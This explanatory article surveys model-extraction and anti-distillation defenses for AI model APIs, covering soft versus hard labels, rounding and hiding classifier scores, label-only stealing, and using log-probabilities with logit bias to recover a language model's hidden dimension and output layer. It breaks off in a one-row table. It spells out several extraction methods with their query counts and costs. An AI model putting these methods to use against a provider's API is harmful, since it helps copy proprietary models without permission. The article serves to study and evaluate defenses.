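# Output perturbation and anti-distillation defenses for model APIs

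## What does a model's answer give away, and how is a defense judged?

Output perturbation and anti-distillation defenses are for companies that sell access to an AI model while keeping the model itself private. A customer sends a prompt to an API, an interface that other programs can call over the internet, and gets an answer back. The customer never sees the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, but anyone who collects enough prompts and answers can train another model on them. The defenses change, reduce or ration what the API returns, so that the answers stay useful to customers but are less useful for training a copy.

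The *teacher* is the model that produces the answers, and the *student* is the model that someone trains on them. This training is called *distillation*. It is one form of *model extraction*, which means reproducing a model's behavior or parameters from its answers to queries. The *provider* is the organization that runs the teacher and offers access to it, and a *distiller* is someone who trains on the teacher's answers without the provider's permission.

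Distillation is not improper in itself, and AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. It objects that distillation gives a competitor expensive capabilities for a fraction of the cost, and that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adds that the threat gives providers a reason to hide probabilities and reasoning from everyone, including honest customers.

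### From scores to probabilities

The simplest case is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, say photographs into cat, dog and truck. For each class it computes a raw score, the *logit*, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities toward each other. Here are two invented photographs, at $T = 1$:

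| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A, logits | 2.00 | 1.94 | −2.00 |
| Photo A, probabilities | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Photo B, logits | 6.00 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Photo B, probabilities | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

An API that returns only the top answer, the *hard label*, returns "cat" for both photos, so the distiller cannot tell the two cases apart. The full set of probabilities, the *soft label*, separates them at once. According to *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), high probabilities on several classes suggest that an image lies close to a decision boundary, where the model's top answer changes from one class to another. Photo A is almost on the boundary between cat and dog. With hard labels alone, a distiller would have to find that boundary by sending many slightly different pictures and checking when the top answer changes.

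The tiny probabilities carry information too. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten-digit classifier that might give one "2" a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and another "2" the reverse. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. The paper proposes raising the temperature to fix this. At $T = 5$, photo B's probabilities become 0.59, 0.23 and 0.18, which makes it easy to see that the picture resembles a dog more than a truck.

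### How a student learns from labels

Training needs a measure of how far the student is from its target. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss. If $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for class $i$ and $q_i$ the student's, the loss on one example is

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. A hard label is the special case where one $p_i$ is 1 and the rest are 0, which leaves only $-\log q$ for the named class.

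At $T = 1$, the slope of this loss with respect to the student's logit for class $i$ is $q_i - p_i$. Training lowers a logit where that difference is positive and raises it where it is negative. Suppose the student gives photo A probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With the hard label "cat", the difference for cat is 0.70 − 1 = −0.30, so training raises the cat logit and moves the student further from the teacher, which gives cat a probability of 0.51. With the soft label, the difference is 0.70 − 0.51 = +0.19, so training lowers the cat logit, and it raises the dog logit.

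Hinton and colleagues measured the benefit of soft labels on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, and 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single offset in its score for that class (without the correction, it got 133 of 1,010 wrong). It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of a 3 that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. This is a concern for providers because the answers to a distiller's queries about one thing can reveal what the teacher has learned about another.

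### Text as training data

A language model works like a classifier that runs repeatedly. Its classes are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a logit for every token, and a softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The system then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Some APIs return each token's *log-probability*, the logarithm of its probability, along with the text. Temperature works as before, so the system almost always picks the most likely token when the temperature is near zero, but often picks unlikely ones at high settings, which makes the text less coherent.

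Most APIs now return only the text. The distiller therefore sees one hard label per position, the token that happened to come up, and trains on it by *supervised fine-tuning*, which means training a model to reproduce given text. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, write the loss for an answer with $N$ token predictions as

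$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log q(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t})$$

where $q(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t})$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token after the text up to that point. This is the hard-label loss from above, averaged over the answer. Each label is poor compared with a full set of probabilities, but there are a lot of them: a single query can bring back a thousand.

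The most valuable text is often the *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on several kinds of data and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions with bare answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on traces from commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The advantage was much smaller on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where bare answers raised the score from 1% to 11% and traces raised it to between 12% and 16%.

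A distiller can use a teacher to grade answers as well as to supply text to copy. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, which requires a way to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Anthropic reports that one of the three laboratories had Claude grade answers against a rubric for this purpose.

### Reading a result

A provider could stop all distillation by returning gibberish, but it would lose its customers. Researchers therefore report two numbers for every defense: the accuracy of the teacher's defended answers, as a proxy for how useful they remain, and the accuracy of a student trained on those answers. Low student accuracy is little evidence of a good defense unless teacher accuracy is also reported. Most defenses have a strength setting, and turning it up lowers both numbers, which traces out a curve. Dao and colleagues state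 that when two defenses have the same teacher accuracy, the one with lower student accuracy protects better.

Papers report the two numbers differently. *ADS-C* (2026), which studies image classifiers, measures "teacher cost" and "student damage" in percentage points. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) uses ratios. *Distillation effectiveness* is the defended student's score divided by the score of a student trained on undefended answers, so 1 means no protection. *Distillation cost* is the fraction of the teacher's score that is lost because of the defense.

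Both numbers should be compared with those for the undefended teacher and a student trained on its ordinary answers. They also need an *undistilled baseline*, the student's accuracy before any training on the teacher's outputs. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that makes the randomness behind the teacher's answers repeat across accounts, so that a distiller with many accounts collects less varied data. On GSM8K, the student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 43.6% undistilled, 73.4% after training on ordinary answers and 62.7% after training on defended ones. Distillation therefore added 29.8 points without the defense and 19.1 with it, so the defense removed more than a third of the gain. Jiang's ratio for this result would be 0.85, which makes the protection look weak because the ratio doesn't account for the student's 43.6% starting point.

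The baseline, the student's score before distillation, also limits how much a defense can hurt a sensible distiller, who would discard the data and keep the original model after noticing that training had made it worse. When Jiang removed the reasoning from the teacher's answers and left only the final result, the student's score on a set of 500 competition problems fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, well below the baseline. The teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Judged only by the student's score, this was the best of the nine defenses Jiang tested, but the drop in the teacher's score makes it nearly unusable for anyone with a math question.

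The last comparison is with *high-temperature sampling*. Any provider can make its text noisier by raising the temperature, without extra engineering, so a more elaborate defense has to beat that. Savani and colleagues compared it with their own method, which favors tokens that harm a student. With temperature alone, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student dropped below its undistilled baseline, whereas with their method the teacher was still at 70% when this happened.

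Accuracy is only a rough measure of usefulness. Dao and colleagues found defended answers with a correct final result but reasoning that was a jumble of stray tokens and mixed languages. A benchmark that checks only the last line marks such an answer correct, so they also had a language model score the fluency of the text. Allouah and colleagues want the quality of the traces and the extra computation needed to generate them reported alongside the two accuracies.

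### What the distiller is able to do

The student's accuracy depends on who trains it, and a provider cannot know in advance which model a distiller will use. Designers therefore often tune a defense against a *proxy student*, a model they choose as a stand-in, and then test whether the defense also works on a different model. Savani and colleagues used a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student.

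The distiller's behavior matters at least as much as the model. A *passive* distiller trains on all the outputs with equal weight. An *adaptive* distiller responds to the defense by throwing out bad answers, giving more weight to good ones, repairing damaged text, asking again, or training the student further. Allouah and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. Their parameter $\rho$ limits how far the distiller may shift the mix of training data from what the provider released, and $\rho = 0$ is the passive case. Even with this limited freedom and no new queries, a distiller raised its student's accuracy from 34% to 52% against the same defended teacher. Jiang tested only passive distillers and is right that a defense that fails against them will also fail against adaptive ones, but success against passive distillers is little evidence that a defense will stop adaptive ones.

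So a claim that a defense works is incomplete until it names the distiller it works against. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, propose a standard way to do that, with three quantities $(Q, D, P)$:

- The *query budget* $Q$ is the total number of calls the distiller can make to the API. Someone with $K$ accounts and a limit of $T$ queries on each has $Q = KT$.
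- The *data budget* $D$ is the number of distinct prompts the distiller has.
- The *interface profile* $P$ describes what the API accepts, what the provider does to an answer before returning it, and what finally comes out.

The distiller is assumed to have no limit on the work they do on their own machines, such as filtering, cleaning up text and training the student, because a provider can limit access to its API but can't control what happens to the answers afterwards.

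Earlier evaluations mostly did not separate the two budgets, $Q$ calls and $D$ prompts. They asked each of a benchmark's training questions exactly once and trained on the answers, so $Q = D$. In practice, good prompts are expensive to write, while repeating one takes only another call. A distiller with $Q$ larger than $D$ can repeat a question until it gets a clean answer, while one with $Q$ smaller than $D$ has to choose which prompts to send.

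The interface profile covers details that look like product decisions. An API may let the caller set the temperature, hold a conversation over several turns, or *prefill* the answer, which means supplying its first words for the model to continue. The provider may cut long answers, filter them or replace the reasoning with a summary, and the API may return log-probabilities or only text. These choices differ between companies and change over time. DeepSeek supports prefilling, while Anthropic dropped it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onward. Libon and colleagues found that a larger query budget and a single prefilled word were enough to reverse the conclusion about antidistillation sampling, so a test result for one API may not hold for the next version of the same product.

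## Does rounding or hiding a classifier's confidence scores stop copying?

The simplest way to make a classifier's answers less useful for copying is to return coarser scores: probabilities with fewer decimals, only the few highest ones, or the top label alone. In 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML ran services for building and querying classifiers, and their APIs returned precise probabilities along with each label. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, trained their own models on Amazon's and BigML's services and then copied them through the API. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input they tested.

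### One equation per probability

The attack is easiest to follow for *logistic regression*, a standard model for yes-or-no questions. The model multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $\beta$, and converts the sum $z$ into a probability:

$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Rearranging the second formula gives $e^{-z} = (1-p)/p$, and taking logarithms gives

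$$w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the *log-odds* of the answer. The distiller chose the inputs and the API returned $p$, so the only unknowns are the $d$ weights and $\beta$. Each answer gives one linear equation, so $d+1$ answers are enough to solve for the whole model if no query is redundant.

Tramèr and colleagues copied models trained on six public and synthetic two-class datasets, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. On Google's platform, the attack would have cost under ten cents, regardless of how much data the model was trained on.

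With more than two classes, each answer gives several equations. They are no longer linear, but a computer can still solve them numerically, and an average of 260 queries was enough for a perfect copy. Copying small neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units the same way took an average of 5,410 queries, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99.9% of inputs.

### What rounding removes

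Suppose an invented model has a single input, $\beta = 0$ and an unknown weight. The distiller sends $x = 1$ and gets back a probability of 0.8808, so the weight is $\ln(0.8808/0.1192) = 2.00$. If the API rounds the probability to 0.88, the distiller calculates 1.99, which is almost the same. If it rounds to 0.9, the distiller calculates 2.20.

Now suppose that the weight is 7.01 and the API's unrounded answer is 0.9991. Rounded to two decimals this becomes 1.00, which has infinite log-odds, and the distiller learns only that the weight is large. The table gives the log-odds that are compatible with some two-decimal answers:

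| Returned probability | Log-odds before rounding |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| 0.88 | 1.95 to 2.04 |
| 0.99 | 4.18 to 5.29 |
| 1.00 | above 5.29 |

The ranges widen because the log-odds change with $p$ at a rate of $1/(p(1-p))$. This rate is 4 at the decision boundary, where $p = 0.5$, and about 100 at $p = 0.99$, so the same rounding error in $p$ causes an error in the log-odds about 25 times as large at $p = 0.99$ as at the boundary.

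But a distiller who can choose the inputs can reduce the effect of rounding. In the second example, they can send $x = 0.1$ instead of $x = 1$. The API computes 0.668 and returns 0.67, which gives a weight of 7.08, about 1% from the true value. To get around rounding, this distiller needs one extra query. Rounding is a bigger obstacle when the distiller has a fixed set of inputs and the model is very confident about most of them.

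Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attack on models with several classes, this time rounding the probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, so BigML's existing practice of returning five gave no protection. Rounding to three or two decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. The experiment measured the error of the copies, not how many extra queries would have made up for the rounding.

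Rounding worked better for some decision trees. A *decision tree* sorts an input through a series of tests, such as whether a person's income is above some threshold, until it reaches an endpoint with a fixed label and confidence score. The attack on trees uses the score to identify the endpoint. The distiller changes one input at a time and watches for a new score, which reveals a test. Rounding can give two endpoints the same score, so the distiller misses the test that separates them. Of six classification trees from BigML's public gallery, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on four. The other two were as easy to copy as before until the scores were rounded to two decimals.

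### Labels alone

Without probabilities, a distiller has no log-odds to put into the equations, but for logistic regression they can still find the boundary. They start from one input labeled "yes" and one labeled "no", test the point halfway between them, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. The log-odds are zero at the boundary, so each boundary point gives one equation, but finding it takes many queries instead of one. The copy reproduces the labels but not the probabilities, because doubling all the weights and $\beta$ changes the probabilities without moving the boundary.

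For models with more classes, Tramèr and colleagues trained a copy on the labels, let it pick the inputs it was least certain about, asked the API about those, and retrained. For neural networks, random inputs did about as well. The average numbers of queries were:

| Model | With probabilities | Labels only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 | 50× |
| Regression with several classes | 260 | 26,000 | 100× |
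| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | 20× |

The last row understates the difference, because the label-only copies of the neural networks agreed with the originals on about 99% of test inputs instead of more than 99.9%. The factors also depend on how closely the distiller wants the copy to match the original. For two-class models, 827 labels chosen by the retraining method gave more than 99% agreement, which lowers the factor from 50 to 20.

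Hiding the confidence scores made copying the average model with several classes a hundred times more expensive, but the cost rose only from 13 cents to 13 dollars at Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries. For the neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues were unsure whether copying from labels would be any cheaper than continuing to pay for the model's answers.

### Larger networks

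Distillers usually train a student on an image classifier's answers and care about the student's accuracy. They don't try to solve for the classifier's parameters, which can number in the tens of millions. Soft labels make the student more accurate for the reasons given earlier, so removing them should lower its accuracy, but the question is by how much.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, tested these defenses on a classifier with 256 classes. They sent it images from large general collections and trained a student model on its outputs. When the API rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the student kept 99% of the accuracy it reached with full scores. It kept 96% when the API returned only the five highest probabilities, 91% with the top two, and between 76% and 84% with the top label alone, depending on the number of queries. Most of the loss therefore came from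 cutting the top five probabilities down to a single label.

The loss from labels alone can be much smaller than that. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in which hiding the scores made almost no difference. The teacher had 64.0% accuracy. A student with the same architecture reached 60.5% from labels alone, and 61.0% and 60.5% in two runs with full scores.

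The likely reason is that the distillers used different kinds of pictures. The distiller in *Caliber* had 25,000 photographs from the same dataset as the test images, so nearly every label was informative. In *Knockoff Nets*, many of the pictures belonged to none of the teacher's classes. A label forces such a picture into one class more or less arbitrarily, whereas the probabilities show which classes it resembles and how much. If this is right, hiding scores protects mainly against distillers who lack suitable data. Neither experiment tested this explanation, however, and comparisons between papers in this field are rough because there is no standard way to design or evaluate these attacks, as *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) points out.

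*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. In every paper that compared the two, students trained on probabilities did better than students trained on labels alone. So confidence scores help a distiller, but how much they help varies a lot with the setup.

### Copying without any data

A distiller with no suitable pictures can train a *generator*, a network that turns random numbers into images, and query the teacher with those images. Earlier methods improved the generator by altering an image slightly and measuring how the teacher's probabilities changed. This fails when the teacher returns only hard labels, because a slight change to the image almost never changes the top label.

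Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, got around this by using the student in the teacher's place. The distiller has all of the student's parameters and can calculate directly how a change to an image would affect its probabilities. The procedure alternates between two steps:

1. The generator produces images, the teacher labels them, and the student trains on the labels.
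2. The generator trains to produce images that resemble a reference collection and that the student spreads evenly over all classes.

The even spread matters because a generator left to itself produces many images of some classes and hardly any of others, and the student then never learns the rare ones. If $\alpha_j$ is the student's average probability for class $j$ over a batch of images, the second step minimizes

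$$\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

which is smallest when all the $\alpha_j$ are equal. This term alone added about 6 points to the student's accuracy. The reference collection can consist of unrelated photographs or even of computer-drawn triangles, rectangles and ellipses.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the teacher's accuracy was 95.6%. A student trained only on labels from 8 million queries reached 92.1% using unrelated photographs and 84.5% using drawn shapes. A version of the method that used full probabilities reached 94.0% and 91.2% respectively, but it made 20 million queries, which may explain some of its lead. On the harder CIFAR-100, the teacher scored 78.5%, while the label-only student scored 72.8% with CIFAR-10 photographs as the reference and 43.6% with shapes. A distiller with no pictures was at a serious disadvantage on CIFAR-100, but anyone with an internet connection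 can get unrelated photographs for free.

The number of queries needed to copy a classifier from its labels alone has fallen quickly. Sanyal and colleagues used 8 million, whereas the best earlier label-only method without data needed 4 billion, 500 times as many, and its student reached only 50% on CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues then used at most 45,000, fewer than the number of images in the teacher's own training set. They used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to produce pictures of the kind the teacher classifies, and got results comparable to those of earlier data-free attacks that used about a hundred times more queries. Their method isn't entirely data-free, since Stable Diffusion itself was trained on an enormous number of real pictures. Orekondy and colleagues put the 2018 price of image recognition at one to two dollars per thousand queries. At that rate, 8 million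 queries would cost $8,000 to $16,000, and 45,000 would cost $45 to $90. A provider that hides its scores to make copying expensive may therefore lose that protection as attacks improve, even if it changes nothing itself.

### Is there a limit to what labels reveal?

Rounding or hiding scores makes a distiller send more queries but doesn't limit how good the copy can become. Sanyal and colleagues cite theoretical work by Chandrasekaran and others showing that a reasonably accurate model always leaks enough information through its labels for someone to extract it eventually. Hiding scores is therefore most useful when something else limits the number of queries.

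Labels can even reveal a network's parameters, as the probabilities did for logistic regression. The research covers networks of *ReLU neurons*, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, gave the first method that in theory recovers an equivalent network from labels alone. It took several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters, but its running time grows exponentially. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, reduced the growth in both queries and running time to polynomial, which is far slower than exponential, and extracted nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers.

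In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) question whether the method runs in polynomial time. It has to find inputs at which a neuron switches between outputting zero and passing its input on, and some neurons almost never switch. The paper shows that a single neuron of this kind can block the attack, and that finding an input at which it switches becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. It also proposes a partial workaround that recovers the missing parameters from later layers. For now, this kind of extraction is a threat to small networks, while ordinary training can copy much larger ones. The teachers that Oliynyk and colleagues copied that way included ResNet-34, a common image classifier with about 21 million parameters.

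A provider that already returns only labels has no scores to round or hide, so further protection means giving some wrong answers. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested this on classifiers for networks of linked items, using a defense that changes each predicted label with 10% probability. A classifier that is normally right 95% of the time would then be right only about 86% of the time, including for honest customers. The paper's own attack, which needs only labels and few queries, still produced better copies than the other attacks tested.

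## What do language-model log-probabilities leak, and what does restricting them achieve?

A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so its API could reveal far more numbers than a classifier's. Two optional settings have given callers access to some of them. OpenAI defines both in *Create chat completion*, a page of its API reference:

- *Log-probabilities.* The API returns the log-probability of each token in the answer. Callers can also ask for the most likely alternatives at each position, such as the top 5 or the top 20.
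- *Logit bias.* The caller picks some tokens and gives each a number between −100 and 100, which the system adds to the token's logit before it chooses the next token. A bias of −100 practically bans a token, and 100 practically forces it.

Developers have ordinary uses for both settings. But in early 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed that an outsider can use the two together to work out facts about a model that its provider keeps secret.

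### Why a model's logits follow a pattern

Inside a language model, a list of numbers called the *hidden state* represents the text so far. The length of this list is the model's *hidden dimension*, $h$. In the last step before the softmax, the model multiplies the hidden state $g$ by a fixed table of weights $W$ to get the logits $z$:

$$z = Wg$$

$W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the hidden state. It has far more rows than columns. The Llama models that Carlini and colleagues cite have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192, and GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

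Take an invented model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Its weights are such that the logit for "cat" is the first hidden number, "dog" is the second, "truck" is their sum, and "tree" is twice the first minus the second. Three different prompts give:

| Hidden state | Cat | Dog | Truck | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

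The third row of logits is the first row plus twice the second. Any other prompt's logits will also be some combination of the first two rows, because the hidden state has only two numbers. In a real model, $h$ independent outputs are enough to build every other output in the same way. So although each output has 100,000 logits, they lie in a subspace with at most $h$ dimensions.

An outsider who can see complete sets of logits can therefore find the hidden dimension by collecting outputs until each new one is a combination of earlier ones. Real outputs contain small rounding errors, so they never match a combination exactly. Both teams therefore used a *singular value decomposition*, which measures how much the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where the variation drops to almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models whose dimensions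 were public, and their estimates were within one of the correct value for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation recovers $W$, but only up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. The outsider learns which combinations of logits the model can produce, but not the coordinates the model uses internally.

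### Seeing logits that the API hides

No commercial API returned complete sets of logits. OpenAI's, for example, returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) described truncating outputs as a rudimentary defense that also hurts honest users.

Logit bias got around this limit. Suppose the most likely token, $R$, has a logit of 10, and the outsider wants to know about an unlikely token $i$ whose logit is 2. They add a bias of $B = 20$ to token $i$, which lifts it to 22 and into the top five. The API now returns a log-probability $y$ of almost exactly 0 for token $i$ and −12 for token $R$. The softmax has subtracted the same constant from both, so it disappears when the outsider takes the difference:

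$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B = 0 + 12 - 20 = -8$$

This is the true gap between 2 and 10. Only gaps matter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With five log-probabilities per call, the outsider can measure four tokens against $R$ at once, so 25,000 calls reveal the complete output for one prompt from a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary. Finding the hidden dimension takes fewer calls per prompt, because the outsider needs the logits of only slightly more than $h$ tokens.

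With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on the company's models. They found that two small models, ada and babbage, have hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding these dimensions cost $1 and $2, and recovering $W$ cost $4 and $12. Finding the dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those dimensions but asked the team not to publish them. The team did not recover $W$ for either version, which they estimated would cost another $2,000 and $8,000.

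Finlayson and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs for less than $1,000 and found that the variation dropped off between dimensions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because hidden dimensions are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the estimate up.

A competitor could do little with this information. $W$ is one layer of many, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because the calculation works only for a plain matrix multiplication. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the hidden dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model. They recommended leaving the interface unchanged, because customers can use the same pattern as a signature to check which model they are getting and whether it has changed.

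### Repairing the interface

Removing log-probabilities while keeping logit bias does not stop the reconstruction. An outsider can raise the bias on a token until the model starts to choose it, and the bias needed at that point is the gap to the top token. Carlini and colleagues compared several versions of the interface:

| What the caller can see and set | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
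|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities, any bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability only, bias of −1 or 0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only, any bias | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The middle row works because lowering an unlikely token's logit by 1 makes the top token very slightly more likely, by an amount that depends on how likely the lowered token was. Limiting the two settings therefore makes the attack slower or less precise but doesn't stop it.

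Removing logit bias stops the attack, as far as either team knew, but customers lose a way to control the text. Carlini and colleagues suggested offering a list of banned tokens instead, which would preserve some of the setting's uses. They also considered adding noise to the logits. Enough noise stops the attack but can make the model less useful. Limiting how many biased queries a customer can send for each prompt would require the provider to track every query and pool the counts across accounts, since one person can open many.

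A provider can also change the model by appending fake dimensions to the hidden state and filling them with random noise too weak to affect the answers. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues pointed to architectures whose outputs don't have the pattern, but these require training a new model.

The two companies chose to restrict the combination. According to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team notified the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable. Developers using OpenAI's API noticed the change when their code stopped working. In the forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*,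 one reports that a bias no longer removed tokens from the list of top log-probabilities, and that the API now returned the top 20 instead of the top 5.

This repair makes the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues estimated that it raises the cost about tenfold, which would bring their $2,000 estimate to around $20,000, a small sum for a company that trains language models. Finlayson and colleagues added that an attacker pays most of this cost only once. In the invented model above, anyone who knows the pattern can calculate the logits for "truck" and "tree" from those for "cat" and "dog". Similarly, once someone has worked out the pattern for a real model with 4,096 dimensions, they can get a complete output with about 800 calls under the original settings instead of 25,000, and they can publish the pattern for others to use.

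Twenty ordinary log-probabilities from a single call still reveal the number format in which a model computes its logits. To identify the format, Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, searched for a constant that, when added to all 20 values, produces numbers that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit format, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 32-bit one. The top logits also contain information about the input beyond what the question asks for. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), simple classifiers using the top 20 logits predicted this information better than chance after training on as few as 100 examples.

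### What log-probabilities are worth to a distiller

The 2024 fix protected the model's parameters. But the change from 5 to 20 log-probabilities made OpenAI's API more useful for training a student model, because it gave a fuller soft label for every token of the answer.

Getting the same information from text alone takes a lot of calls. Suppose the teacher gives some token a probability of 0.10. A distiller who sees only text can estimate this by asking the same question $n$ times and counting how often the token comes up. The standard error of that estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. To bring it down to 0.01, the distiller needs

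$$n = \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.01^2} = 900$$

samples. An API with log-probabilities returns the number in one call, along with those for every other position in the answer. Less likely tokens are even more expensive to measure. Estimating a probability of 0.001 with the same relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 samples. All the samples must also follow exactly the same text, so beyond the first token of the answer the distiller needs an API that allows prefilling.

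But a distiller does not have to measure any of these probabilities to train a good student. For each token, the slope of the loss is the student's probability minus the label, which for sampled text is 1 if the token came up and 0 if it did not. Suppose the student already agrees with the teacher that the probability is 0.10. The soft label gives a slope of 0 and leaves the student alone. Sampled text gives −0.90 one time in ten and +0.10 the other nine times. Each sample pushes the student away from the right answer, but the pushes cancel out on average:

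$$0.10 \times (-0.90) + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 0$$

Text sampled at a temperature of 1 gives a student the same training signal as the full probabilities, but with more noise, which more text reduces. Log-probabilities should therefore help most when the distiller has few prompts or can make few queries. But they refer to the teacher's tokens, so a student that splits text into different tokens can't use them directly.

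How much accuracy log-probabilities add for a language-model student is less clear. For image classifiers, the advantage of full scores over labels ranged from almost nothing to about a quarter of the student's accuracy. Nearly all research on language-model defenses assumes the distiller collects only text, so it gives little guidance. Libon and colleagues name just one defense paper that assumes the distiller also gets log-probabilities. They left log-probabilities out of their own experiments because using them would have required changing how the student trains.

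### Who still returns them

By late 2026, OpenAI had removed log-probabilities from its strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out the log-probability setting for both GPT-6.2 models, which came out in November. In the GPT-6 family, availability depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless reasoning is off, which implies that it works when reasoning is off. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists log-probabilities as unsupported on GPT-6 Astra, where developers cannot turn reasoning off.

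Google has been less consistent. A user in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* hit a daily limit on requests with log-probabilities after three calls. In July 2025, Google officially introduced the feature on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, with *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* later found that it had stopped working for the Gemini 2.5 models without an announcement. It came back for at least one of them, since J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities while the newer models did not. The reply on Google's developer forum was that the lack of support was intentional for all 3.X models.

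| Model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No |
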